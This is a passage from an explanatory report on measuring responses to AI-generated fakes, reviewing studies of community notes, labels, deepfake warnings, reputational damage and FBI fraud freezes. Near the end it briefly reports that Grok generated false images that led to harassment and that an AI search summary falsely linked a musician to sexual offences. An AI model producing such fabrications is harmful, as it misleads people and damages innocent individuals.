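A note can slow one post without discouraging its author from making another. Losing followers would be one deterrent, because it would shrink the audience for the next fake. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (Bobek and Pröllochs, 2025) tracked the daily follower counts of 2,142 accounts from a week before to two weeks after each of 3,516 posts in 2024. The study compared accounts whose posts had received a visible note with accounts whose posts had not, or had not yet, and found no meaningful loss of followers. The counts are net, so they would not show whether some followers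 left and new ones replaced them. The study excluded accounts with 500 followers or fewer and those with more than ten notes, so the result may not hold for the most frequent offenders. Borenstein and colleagues mention another study in which accounts gained followers after a note.

*Community corrections have divergent downstream effects across corrected accounts* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) examined what accounts posted after being corrected. The study compared 29,049 posts that received a displayed note with 28,886 similar posts that did not, and tracked the 19,854 accounts behind them for four weeks before and after the note.

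The results depended on which notes the researchers counted. Across all notes, including repeated notes to the same account, accounts that received notes published 2.9% more original posts afterwards than the comparison accounts did. When the researchers counted only each account's first note, they found no statistically significant overall change. They also used a language model to identify misleading posts. In the four days after a first note, accounts published an estimated 3.8% more of these than expected, with a margin of error from 0.7% fewer to 8.4% more. Any drop in misleading posts over those four days was therefore probably tiny.

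The same paper splits accounts by how many notes they received during the whole study. Accounts that received one note posted 2.4% less afterwards, while those that received more posted 4.4% more after their first. Sorting accounts by their final number of notes could produce this pattern even if notes changed nobody's behaviour, because an account that posts more has more chances to receive a second note. The split therefore doesn't show that notes teach some people and provoke others.

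Sorting accounts by what they did before their first note is safer. Among the quarter of accounts whose earlier posts were the most misleading, original posts rose by 10.2% after the first note and misleading original posts rose by 8.3%. The second increase was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The findings give little reason to think that notes reduce the supply of fakes, and some reason to worry that the worst offenders post more after receiving one. Estimates of how notes affect single posts do not capture these changes in how much accounts post.

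### Newer evidence from X and Meta

The figures for views on X are now more than three years old. Slaughter and his colleagues stopped collecting data in June 2023, when X closed its low-cost access for academics and further collection became too expensive. Chuai's team had data on reposts for another year, and found that the reduction after a note had grown to 70.5% for posts from June 2024, the last month of data. If only a quarter of a post's reposts were still to come when the note appeared, even that reduction would cut its lifetime reposts by about 18%.

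X now shows notes sooner after approval and automatically copies a note to other posts with the same image, which should help with fakes that many accounts upload. In late 2025 it began letting AI accounts write notes, as R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* describes, though human raters still decide which ones appear. The lifetime reduction in views may now be well above 5.5%, but nobody has published a comparable estimate.

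The best recent evidence from Facebook concerns professional fact-checks. For *Fact-Checking and Misinformation*, Cagé, Gallo and colleagues worked with Agence France-Presse for 18 months from December 2021. One of them joined its French fact-checking team and recorded 944 false stories that the team considered. According to Indicator, a publication about online deception, the researchers compared stories the team had fact-checked with similar ones it had not, and found that fact-checks reduced the reach of false posts on Facebook. Facebook labels and demotes such posts, but users' own reactions may also explain part of the fall. The comparison is imperfect because journalists left some stories unchecked when they couldn't find definitive evidence. Those stories were probably harder to disprove and may have spread differently.

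There is no similar estimate for Meta's community notes. Indicator reports that when Meta announced it would extend them to Latin America, it said users in the United States were producing twice as many notes a day as fact-checkers had produced fact-checks. That figure does not show whether fewer people saw the fakes. According to a public comment to the Oversight Board (2025), neither Meta nor TikTok publishes the notes, the ratings or the algorithm that selects them. Without that data, outside researchers cannot repeat for Facebook what Slaughter and his colleagues did for X.

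## Judging a response by what viewers believe and feel

Psychologists and communication researchers look at what people think after seeing the fake and the response. By this standard, a response works if viewers end up with true beliefs about the event and a fair opinion of anyone the fake shows. This measure can detect a debunk's effect on someone who was already fooled, whereas view counts can't, and they don't distinguish people who believed a fake from people who laughed at it.

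Belief is also easier to test in a controlled experiment. Researchers can recruit volunteers, show them all the same fake and randomly choose who also sees a correction. Any other differences between the two groups are due to chance, so researchers can use the uncorrected group to estimate what the corrected group would have believed without the correction.

Because surveys use different rating scales, researchers often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's answers vary. If a correction lowers belief by 0.25 SD, the average person who saw it believes the fake more strongly than about 40% of people who didn't see it. That is a real shift, but the two groups' answers still mostly overlap.

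### Labels that appear with the fake

Fact-check labels have been studied the longest. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments, which generally found that these labels reduce belief in false posts and willingness to share them, even among people inclined to dismiss the labels as biased. The paper also reports two new experiments that tested whether labels work on AI-generated images, and whether it matters if a label describes how an image was made or warns that it could mislead.

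In October 2023, 3,223 Americans each saw one social media post from a set of 14. Each post contained an image that journalists or fact-checkers had found to be AI-generated and misleading. One group saw the post without a label, and the others saw it labelled as AI-generated, artificial, manipulated or false. Participants said how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information. After an unrelated task that drew their attention away from the label, they rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

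Across all four labels, belief fell by 0.21 SD. The "AI-generated" label had the smallest effect of the three the paper reports separately, at 0.14 SD, compared with 0.23 SD for "false" and 0.27 SD for "manipulated". The difference between "AI-generated" and "false" could be due to chance.

The second experiment, in December 2023, had 4,356 participants and 29 posts. This time the researchers built the labels from two parts, either of which could be left out. The first part said that the image was AI-generated or that it was edited or digitally altered. The second part warned that the image could mislead people. Each part lowered belief by 0.12 to 0.18 SD on average. A label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 SD, the largest reduction reported in either experiment, though neither part increased the other's effect.

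Labels had less effect on what people said they would do. Averaged over all labels, stated willingness to share fell by 0.15 SD in the first experiment and 0.11 SD in the second. The plain "AI-generated" label, the closest to what several large platforms use, made no significant difference to sharing, liking, commenting or looking for information in either experiment. Someone who judged that label by reposts alone would probably conclude that it had failed, even though it had made people more doubtful.

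### A Dutch experiment with weaker results

Weikmann and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion after testing 1,018 people in the Netherlands in April 2025. They used Grok, an image generator available on X, to illustrate five false claims about climate change and five about immigration. One image showed the Frisian Islands under water. Each participant saw one post, either with no label or with a label that attributed the verdict to an AI system, to fact-checkers or to other users through a community note. The labels were otherwise worded the same, saying that the photo was AI-generated and that the claim was misleading.

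Participants rated the credibility of the picture and their belief in the claim on seven-point scales.

| Label | Credibility of the picture | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.72 | 3.07 |
| AI system | 3.50 | 2.84 |
| Fact-checkers | 3.46 | 2.76 |
| Community note | 3.33 | 2.69 |

Every label had a lower average than no label, but the differences between the four groups were not statistically significant for credibility (p = 0.069) or belief (p = 0.14). A p-value is the probability of seeing differences at least this large if the labels had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The team concluded from the combined results for the two topics that labels were ineffective.

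The experiment is better evidence that labels have small effects than that they have none. Average belief fell by about 0.12 to 0.19 SD, depending on the label, which is close to what Wittenberg's team found for individual labels. With roughly 255 people in each group, a comparison between one label and no label has a margin of error of about 0.17 SD either way, so the experiment could easily have missed effects of that size. If the four groups were equal in size, combining the three labels gives a fall of about 0.17 SD in credibility and 0.16 SD in belief, and both would probably be statistically significant. This calculation was made after the fact, so it deserves less weight than a planned test.

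The researchers then analysed the topics separately and again found nothing significant for climate change. For immigration, belief in the claim differed between groups (p = 0.012), but only the community note differed significantly from no label. The note lowered average belief from 3.31 to 2.56, or 0.37 SD. The picture's credibility also differed between groups overall (p = 0.035), but no single label passed the stricter test for comparing several pairs. The community note came closest (p = 0.057).

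Community notes also reduced the credibility of the fake immigration pictures more among people with stronger anti-immigration attitudes. This is encouraging because these people had found the pictures more credible to begin with. But the team tested many combinations of label, topic and attitude, and some would look significant by chance. Other researchers would need to repeat the result before anyone relies on it.

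### Judging guilt from a video known to be fake

A video can influence a viewer's judgement even when the viewer accepts that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky's *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (2026) tested this in experiments where the warning came before the video, when it should be most likely to work.

In the first two experiments, participants watched a secretly filmed conversation in which John Carter, a fictional local official, admitted taking a bribe. In the fake version, software had replaced the actor's face with someone else's. A control group watched a version in which slot machine noise covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say". They also explained their answers in their own words.

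The second experiment, with 275 participants, compared a specific warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake with a generic warning that deepfakes exist. Some groups watched a genuine recording of the same confession.

| Video and warning | Average guilt rating | Judged him guilty because of the video |
|---|---|---|
| Control (confession inaudible) | −0.29 | 10% |
| Fake, no warning | 2.14 | 86% |
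| Fake, generic warning | 0.73 | 62% |
| Fake, specific warning | 0.62 | 47% |
| Genuine, no warning | 2.18 | 90% |
| Genuine, generic warning | 1.49 | 82% |
| Genuine, specific warning | 1.29 | 66% |

Without a warning, the fake confession raised the guilt rating by 2.43 points over the control. With the specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.91 points, a reduction of a little over three fifths. Even so, nearly half of the people who received the warning still based a guilty verdict on the video.

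Some of them may not have believed the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at warned participants who said that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, 28 of these 52 people (54%) still relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. In the second, 21 of 47 did (45%).

The results for the generic warning also suggest that viewers' judgements of whether the video is real and whether Carter is guilty do not always change together. Only the specific warning made participants more likely to think that the video was a deepfake, but guilt ratings were almost the same after both warnings. A survey with only the question "Is this video real?" would have made the specific warning look far more effective than the generic one, although they protected Carter about equally well.

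The third experiment, in September 2024, replaced the official with a vegan influencer who appeared to confess to eating a burger in a fully AI-generated video. The specific warning reduced the share of viewers who believed the confession because of the video, from 87.5% to 56%. Of the 30 people who received the warning and said the video was fake, half still relied on the video.

### Why the influence persists

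Psychologists have found this continued-influence effect with many kinds of misinformation. One explanation is that people build a mental account of an event, and a correction leaves a gap in it. If the official didn't take the bribe, people are left without an explanation, and they may prefer a doubtful one to none. A correction that says what really happened may therefore work better than one that says only that the video is fake.

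Other explanations make the effect look less alarming. Participants were judging Carter, a fictional man, from a video that was fake even within the fiction. Some may have treated it like a film, where a character who confesses is guilty even though everyone knows the scene is staged. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out, although no participant's written answers suggested such confusion. Real viewers also have other evidence, such as the person's denial and what friends or newspapers say.

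Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, confirmed the main result with far larger samples. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in Britain read about a fictional hit-and-run accident. Some then watched a deepfake in which a supposed witness named a local politician as the driver. A deepfake warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt, but people who received it still rated him guiltier than people who had seen no video did.

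In the second experiment, the researchers also tried to reduce the fake's effect by discrediting the witness. A voiceover introduced her either as a respected doctor or as a publicity-seeker with fraud convictions. The hostile introduction lowered guilt ratings, but even combined with a warning, it removed only about half of the fake's effect.

Part of the effect that remained after the warning may have been reasonable suspicion rather than irrationality. The warning said the content was likely to be false but didn't explain who made the video or why. A participant who thought there was a one-in-five chance that the witness was genuine would have had some reason to suspect the politician. A firmer warning with evidence might have reduced the effect further.

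### Damaged reputations

Judgements about public figures test the second half of the standard, that viewers should end up with a fair opinion of the person in the fake. *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run in 2021. More than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands took part in three surveys over about a week (Petrova, 2026, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*).

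The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, a leading Democrat, apparently sympathising with the rioters who broke into the US Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, appearing to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech. Some participants read advice on spotting false news before they watched, and others read a point-by-point fact-check immediately afterwards.

Most viewers found the fakes much less believable than genuine videos, and the fact-checks made the fakes less believable still. But opinions of both politicians fell, and the fact-checks did not restore them. Opinions fell most among the politicians' own supporters, while people who already disliked the politicians had little room to lower their opinions further. The advice on false news had almost no measurable effect.

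By the end of the week, most of the damage to the politicians' reputations had disappeared, even among people who had seen no fact-check. Without that comparison group, researchers who surveyed viewers on the first and last days might have mistakenly credited the fact-check with the recovery. The fading also suggests that a single fake does limited lasting harm to a well-known politician, although American participants who watched the video twice thought worse of Pelosi than those who watched it once.

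*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,085 participants in which fake videos implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The videos damaged attitudes, emotions and voting intentions, whether they were made with AI or simpler editing, but text-only versions did not. Reading a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the damage and in some cases eliminated it.

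The results probably differed because the fakes did their damage in different ways. If voters turn against a politician because they think he took a bribe, proof that he didn't removes their reason. Viewers of the Pelosi video largely doubted it already, so a fact-check could add little. Their opinions may have fallen because the clip linked her with something repellent, and a factual correction doesn't obviously undo that association. This explanation is untested, and the two experiments also used different politicians and fakes. It is safer for evaluators to ask about both belief and reputation than to assume that one follows the other.

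### Knowing that AI wrote a message

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI label makes readers resist an argument. Each of the 1,601 American participants read a short message, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, in favour of a policy such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told one group that an expert AI model wrote the message, told another that a human policy expert did, and told the rest nothing about the author.

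The messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people shown the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but their support rose by nearly the same amount as that of people shown no label. The margin of error for the label's effect runs from 1.7 points less persuasion to 2.0 points more, so the label is unlikely to have removed as much as a fifth of the messages' effect. The label also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the messages were or whether they would share them.

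This result only partly applies to misinformation. The researchers had corrected any factual errors in the messages, and a sound argument is no worse because a machine wrote it, so readers who ignored the label may have been sensible. Fake photographs are different, since a photograph is supposed to be evidence that something happened and loses that value if a computer generated it. Almost everybody believed this label and it changed nothing, so the experiment does rule out using belief in a label to measure its success.

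### Corrections before and after the fake

The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium based in Switzerland, has combined the results of much of this research in a meta-analysis. The analysis covers 60 effects from 24 publications, with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report* (2026), giving people corrective information before the misinformation was the most consistently effective countermeasure. Labels reduced credibility modestly on average, but their effects varied too widely for the panel to recommend relying on them alone.

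*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), by two of the panel's scientists, puts the first effect, the reduction in credibility, at 0.17 to 0.43 SD. The intervention consisted of short explanations of how AI systems generate content, reminders that these systems make errors, and prompts to think about accuracy. The paper adds that a badly designed label can have no effect or even backfire.

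The finding concerns general lessons about AI given before people see a fake, so it isn't advice about debunks. Once a video is circulating, such a lesson can only prepare people for the next one. People who haven't yet seen the video can still get a warning with it, as a label or note, but results for those warnings vary. For people the video has already fooled, the relevant evidence comes from experiments in which the correction came after the fake.

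One of these directly compared the two approaches, using a misleading article written with AI. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A lesson lowered trust in AI-generated information, as intended, but did not significantly reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning. Neither did a disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading. In the second experiment, a debunk shown after the article reduced its influence, and the lesson and debunk together eliminated it.

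That seems to contradict the meta-analysis, but the two used different measures. The meta-analysis mostly summarises how accurate or credible people rated a falsehood, whereas Spearing's team measured whether the falsehood affected people's reasoning. General distrust can lower the ratings without changing the effect on reasoning. The panel's ranking concerns how consistently each method works and doesn't show that late corrections fail. The experiments with later corrections suggest that a good debunk can undo much of a false belief, though repairing a reputation is less certain.

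An evaluation of a response to a fake that actually circulated needs separate estimates for people who saw the fake and the correction together and for people who believed the fake before seeing the correction. Most label experiments cover only the first group, so applying their results to everyone who saw a video would overstate the label's effect.

### Effects on true posts and unlabelled fakes

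Labels also change how people see other posts. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,354 people who rated the truth of news posts with pictures. These posts combined true and false claims with human-made and AI-generated pictures, whereas the posts in the Wittenberg experiments were all AI-generated and misleading.

AI labels lowered belief in false claims with AI-generated pictures, as intended. But they also made participants less willing to believe true claims with labeled pictures, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Participants seem to have taken the label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the post was reliable. Similarly, Wittenberg's participants said that even the plain "AI-generated" label helped them at least somewhat to decide whether a post was true.

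An AI label on the Evin Prison video might have led some viewers to doubt a real strike. Genuine footage with a false caption gets no AI label, so it might become more convincing on a platform that labels AI images.

False warnings can also discredit genuine evidence. In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a false warning that the genuine confession was a deepfake cut the share of people who judged Carter guilty because of it from 90% to 66%. A generic warning also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine video, although it didn't persuade people that the video was fake. In the third experiment, the false warning made no significant difference to guilt ratings. The effect of the false warning in the second experiment would benefit corrupt officials, who could dismiss real recordings as AI.

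It is still unclear whether warnings make people more or less trusting of other content. Some earlier research found that when only some false content is labeled, the rest seems to have been checked, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. Other studies found that warnings also make people doubt true content. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues saw a sign of this wider doubt, as people who received the deepfake warning also rated the accompanying voiceover as less reliable.

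### Why a test needs true items

Suppose a survey asks people about several true posts and several false ones, before and after two possible responses. The numbers here are invented.

| | False posts believed | True posts believed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No response | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Response A | 40% | 78% | 38 points |
| Response B | 40% | 60% | 20 points |

Suppose responses A and B both cut belief in false posts by 20 points, but B also cuts belief in true ones. A survey with only false posts would rate them equally, even though only A helps people tell true from false.

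Signal detection analysis formalises this distinction. It separates a person's ability to tell true from false from a general tendency to answer "false". The usual measure of ability is

d′ = z(share of true posts believed) − z(share of false posts believed)

where z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations above or below the midpoint. In the example, d′ is 0.59 with no response, 1.03 with response A and 0.51 with response B. By this measure, response B leaves people slightly worse at telling the difference than they were before.

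Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos that explained how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation or art. Participants afterwards classified more online news as false, but signal detection analysis found no improvement in their ability to tell true from false. A test with only false news would have made the videos look effective.

Studies of labels should also test belief in false posts that carry no label. Suppose a label lowers belief in the fakes that carry it by 20 percentage points and raises belief in all other fakes by 5. If a platform labels one fake in five, and people see every fake equally often, the average change in belief is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0. The label would look effective in a study of only labelled posts, but people would believe as many fakes as before. Nobody has measured these two effects together on a real platform,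 so the real net effect could be better or worse.

By the same logic, evaluating the response to a single incident requires at least three questions. An evaluator could ask viewers whether the false claim is true, whether a related true claim is true, and what they think of the person or group shown in the fake. With the Evin Prison video, a good response would have lowered belief that the footage was genuine without lowering belief that Israel had hit the prison.

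### From surveys to real feeds

Survey experiments make participants spend time on posts and warnings that they could scroll past in a feed. Weikmann's team kept each post on screen for at least 12 seconds, and Spearing's 2026 experiments showed the warning on its own for at least five. Even so, some of Wittenberg's participants said they missed the label at first, although they had only one post to look at. More people would miss it in a crowded feed, so labels there probably change average belief less than they did in the experiments.

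The audience also differs, because researchers assign fakes at random to volunteers from survey panels, whereas platforms show them to people their systems predict will be interested. These viewers may be more likely to believe the fake and harder to correct, or a correction may help them more because they start with more false belief, as with the community notes on immigration. An average from a survey of the general public doesn't show which is true of a particular video.

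Most experiments measure belief within minutes. Wittenberg's team found that the effect of labels outlasted a short distraction, but couldn't tell how much longer it would last. Experiments by Hameleers and colleagues suggest that harm to a reputation can fade within days, and the effect of a correction may fade as well. A false rumour that fades in a week may do little harm months before an election but a great deal just before one.

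Several of the studies are already dated. The 2021 deepfakes relied on voice actors and had small visual flaws, and Wittenberg's images circulated in 2023. Fakes are now more convincing, but viewers may also be more suspicious. The panel's meta-analysis found that scepticism towards AI-generated pictures and video has increased over time, while people have come to rate AI-generated text as more credible. Higher average scepticism still doesn't protect everyone. In March 2026, Gérard Araud, a former French ambassador to Israel, shared a fake video of missiles falling on Tel Aviv. The research also comes overwhelmingly from the United States and Western Europe, so it provides little evidence of how people elsewhere would respond.

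Some differences between surveys and real incidents could make surveys understate the effect of a response. Real community notes usually explain the error and link to a source, whereas the experimental labels were short. What people say about sharing may also be a poor guide to what they do, since notes on X cut later reposts by almost half. The experiments are therefore more reliable for the direction of effects and for comparing responses than for predicting the size of the effect in any one incident. Labels and debunks usually lower belief in the fake they address, though some of its influence often remains, and warnings about deception do more than statements of origin.

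A platform could get a better estimate by running the experiment on its own users. After the Haifa video, Meta could have sent a debunk immediately to a random half of the people who had watched it, and to the other half three days later. A short survey on the second day would have compared the beliefs of people who had read the debunk with those of people still waiting for it. The difference would have measured the debunk's effect on viewers the fake had actually reached, and everyone would still have received the correction.

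## Judging a response by the damage that follows

Fraud investigators, insurers and police officers usually care less about who saw or believed a fake than about the damage it did. By their standard, a response worked only if victims lost less money, fewer people got hurt, or somebody kept a job or won an election they would otherwise have lost. This standard measures harm directly, but the quality of the evidence depends heavily on the kind of damage.

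### Money lost to scams

Fraud is the clearest case because each victim loses a definite sum and many victims report it. Americans can report it to the Federal Bureau of Investigation's (FBI) Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams made up 19% of those complaints but 71% of the losses, or about $145,000 per complaint. Many of these scams use a deepfake of a celebrity or chief executive to recommend the investment. Scams in which a caller imitates a relative in distress, often with a cloned voice, cost victims over $5 million.

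The FBI's $893 million figure includes scams in which a chatbot only wrote the messages and leaves out victims who never realised that the scammer used AI, so it does not measure losses to deepfakes. The FBI thinks there are many such victims, since people reported losing more than $8 billion to investment scams of all kinds. The agency also did not count AI complaints separately before 2025, so a higher figure for 2026 could mean only that more victims recognised the technology.

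Even so, complaints give a much fuller picture than incident databases do. Atherton's roundup for November 2025 to January 2026 lists 108 new incidents of all kinds. One entry covers fake investment adverts that reportedly cost 5,000 Swedes 500 million kronor, an average of 100,000 kronor (roughly $10,000) each. Atherton told TIME that journalists report only a fraction of the harm people experience (Booth, 2026, *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*).

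### Money frozen after a report

Responses to fraud can also be measured in money. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes how the agency tries to stop a transfer after a victim has sent it:

1. The victim asks their own bank to recall the money and files a complaint with the details of the transfer.
2. If the case meets the criteria, an FBI team sends the details to the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account.
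3. If the money has already moved on, the team can ask the next bank to freeze it there.

The table gives the results for 2025. The amount at stake in foreign accounts is the FBI's total minus its domestic figure.

| Where the money went | Cases | Amount at stake | Amount frozen | Share frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US accounts | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Foreign accounts | 326 | $331 million | $172 million | 52% |
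| All | 3,900 | $1,164 million | $679 million | 58% |

This rate measures the response much more directly than a fall in views does. It is in dollars, like the harm, and it is unusually easy to guess what would have happened without the response, because a thief who controls an account will normally empty it. In August 2025, for example, homebuyers wired more than $449,000 to someone impersonating their attorneys. The real attorneys tried to contact the receiving bank without success. After a request from the FBI, the bank confirmed that the full amount was still there and on hold. The bank may have acted on its own suspicions, but the FBI's request probably made the difference.

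The rate counts money that was frozen, which may not have been returned to victims. The 3,900 cases are also a tiny share of the roughly one million complaints the FBI received in 2025, and the $679 million equals about 3% of all reported losses. A 58% success rate in the cases where the FBI acted could therefore mean only a very small reduction in total fraud.

The FBI also doesn't say what share of the frozen money came from scams that used AI. The freeze rate for those scams is probably lower, because freezing works through banks and about three quarters of the AI-related losses involved cryptocurrency. Most past freezes involved business email compromise, in which a thief poses as a supplier or manager and requests a payment.

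Responding to one case can also reduce harm in another. In March 2025 the FBI asked a bank to freeze an account that had received over $1.3 million from an elderly victim in Missouri. A month later, a city government in Oregon wired more than $6 million to the same account. The bank remembered the earlier request and raised the alarm, and the sending bank recalled the money. Someone assessing only the Missouri case would miss this larger saving.

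Through Operation Level Up, the FBI also contacts people who are still sending money to cryptocurrency investment scammers. In 2025 it notified 3,780 victims, of whom 78% did not know they were being scammed. One was about to withdraw $750,000 from a retirement account. Each notification is a debunk delivered individually to someone the fake has already deceived. The FBI estimates it saved these victims $226 million, or about $60,000 each. That figure is less certain than the amount frozen, because it depends on how much more each victim would have sent. Some would have run out of money or become suspicious without a call.

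### The fake explosion at the Pentagon

Markets should be another easy case, since exchanges record prices every second. On the morning of Monday 22 May 2023, an apparently AI-generated image of black smoke beside a building spread on Twitter with claims of an explosion at the Pentagon, the US military headquarters. News reports give the following order of events, in New York time:

- **After 9:30.** The image spread widely just after the stock market opened, according to an Associated Press story in the Dumas Clarion. It had first appeared on Facebook, and accounts with millions of followers, including the Russian state network RT, shared it on Twitter.
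- **Just past 10:00.** The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell to its low for the session, about 0.3% down, according to The Standard's *Bogus photo of explosion at Pentagon jolts stocks*.
- **Minutes later.** The index recovered. An Agence France-Presse story in The New Arab puts the disturbance at "a few minutes", and TRT World at ten minutes or more.
- **Just before 10:30.** The local fire department tweeted that there had been no explosion, according to Tom Kertscher, a fact-checker at PolitiFact.

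The Standard and TRT World both link the recovery to news that the image was a hoax. But if these times are right, the index had probably recovered most of its loss before the fire department's tweet. Other corrections may have come sooner. The Standard also quotes a Pentagon duty officer and a tweet from the local police, and Michigan Public (2023) quotes a joint statement from the fire department and the Pentagon's own police. Prices could also have recovered without any official denial. Traders could have worked out that the image was fake, because no reporter in Washington confirmed an explosion and the building in the picture wasn't the Pentagon.

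It isn't even certain that the image caused the fall. Snopes, another fact-checking site, says only that it "may have caused" a slight dip. Indexes often move by 0.3% in a morning for no clear reason. The best evidence that the image caused the fall is that gold and US government bonds, which investors buy when they are frightened, rose briefly at the same time. Comparing minute-by-minute prices with the time of each correction would help, but it wouldn't show what prices would have done if no one had corrected the image.

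The size of the damage is also unclear. PetaPixel's *AI-Generated Image of Pentagon Explosion Caused Markets to Dip* (2023) reports a 30-point fall and a "$500 billion" swing in market value. The index then stood near 4,200 and its companies were worth around $35 trillion, so a 30-point fall is about 0.7%, or $250 billion. The $500 billion figure makes sense only if it counts both the fall and the rebound. A 0.3% fall would be about $100 billion.

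None of these sums is the amount people lost. Investors who held their shares through the dip lost nothing. Those who sold during it lost money, but the buyers gained the same amount when prices recovered. In a hypothetical case where investors sold $2 billion of shares at an average of 0.2% below the proper price, the fake would have moved $4 million from one group of traders to another. A correction issued after those trades would not have returned the money.

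### Disorder, illness and reputations

Damage to public order and health is harder to count, and harder still to trace to one fake. Atherton's roundup includes AI-generated videos of home intruders that allegedly led to dozens of police call-outs in the Netherlands. Call-outs are a good measure because police log each one and can ask the caller what they saw. Police could also work out how many hours officers spent on them. It would be much harder to show that somebody with a real emergency waited longer as a result. If call-outs fell after a public warning, the warning might not be the cause, because videos of this kind also go out of fashion on their own.

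The harm caused by a fake can be hard to separate from the harm caused by the real event behind it. After the killing of Renee Good in Minneapolis in January 2026, the chatbot Grok reportedly generated false images of an immigration agent without his mask. People online then misidentified someone as the agent and harassed that person. The images plausibly led to that harassment, although somebody still had to attach a name to an invented face. They do not plausibly account for the wider anger in the city, because the killing was real. An evaluator who counted every threat or protest that week would greatly overestimate the damage from the images, and might then conclude that debunking them had achieved nothing.

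Health harm usually leaves even less evidence. Another entry concerns a deepfake of Elon Musk promoting a fraudulent "17-hour" diabetes treatment. A buyer's bank statement would show what they paid, but only medical records would show whether they stopped taking insulin and became ill as a result, and only if a doctor had asked why.

Evaluators can count damage to a reputation when it leads someone to make a decision. For example, a Canadian musician reportedly lost a concert after an AI-generated Google summary falsely linked him to sexual offences. The concert fee gives a figure for the loss, and the organiser can explain the cancellation. Without such a decision, evaluators have to rely on opinion surveys, and the harm that surveys detect can fade within days, at least for well-known politicians.

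### When fewer views do not mean less damage

Views are a good proxy for damage only if every thousand views prevented also prevents roughly the same amount of damage. That may be true of an advert for a cheap fake remedy that thousands of people buy, but it often isn't true of other fakes.

Damage is a noisy measure of a response partly because a few victims can suffer most of it. Suppose a scam advert gets 500,000 views and ten people lose $500,000 in total, nine of them $5,000 each and the tenth $455,000. If a bank stops only the largest transfer, damage falls by 91% and views stay the same. If the platform instead removes the advert halfway through, views fall by half, but the change in damage depends mostly on whether the tenth victim had already seen it. Over many such adverts, removal might still reduce damage by about half on average, but the damage from any one advert is weak evidence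 of how well removal works.

Damage can also happen very quickly. Suppose a fake like the Pentagon image gets ten million views in a day, but all the panicked selling happens in the first ten minutes, by which time 300,000 people have seen it. A label added later that day that prevents four million views cuts total exposure by 40% but prevents none of the trading losses. A denial in the third minute that prevents 200,000 views cuts exposure by only 2%, but might prevent most of the losses.

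Measuring corrected beliefs can mislead in the same way. Sexual deepfakes humiliate the person they show even if everyone knows that the images are fake, so a debunk leaves most of that harm in place. Beliefs and votes are also only loosely connected. Simon and Altay, two communication researchers, point out in *Don't Panic Yet* that fact-checks reliably correct false beliefs but have negligible influence on feelings towards a candidate or voting intentions. Judging a debunk by a survey of beliefs would therefore overstate its effect on the election.

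Totals for a whole country have the same weakness. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) collected 112 fakes that circulated between January 2025 and March 2026 and found that people had seen them tens of millions of times. Those views could have caused a lot of damage or almost none, depending on what viewers did next.

### The argument that most fakes do little damage

Some researchers doubt that AI misinformation usually causes much harm for a response to remove. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argue that three common fears about generative AI's effect on misinformation are overblown.

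One fear is that AI will produce far more misinformation. The counterargument is that demand, rather than supply, limits how much of it people consume. False stories were already free and plentiful, and most went unnoticed. A small and very active minority consumes most of them, typically strong partisans or people with little trust in institutions. People's attention is also limited, so additional false stories mostly compete with existing ones.

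AI may make misinformation more convincing, but Photoshop could already make a fake picture look real, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets, so they would rarely see the better fakes. AI can also improve reliable journalism. Misleading content is so much rarer than reliable content that, according to the paper, AI would have to increase its appeal 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to tip the balance toward misinformation.

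The third fear is that AI will tailor falsehoods to each reader. The three researchers answer that reaching people is the expensive part, which AI does not make cheaper, and that targeted political adverts have small effects anyway. This part of their case has weakened the most since 2023, when they could say that language models held no direct information about their users. Chatbots now often draw on earlier conversations.

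A debunk may be fast, accurate and widely read and still prevent almost no damage. An evaluator who sees no damage after a debunk might therefore wrongly conclude that the debunk prevented it.

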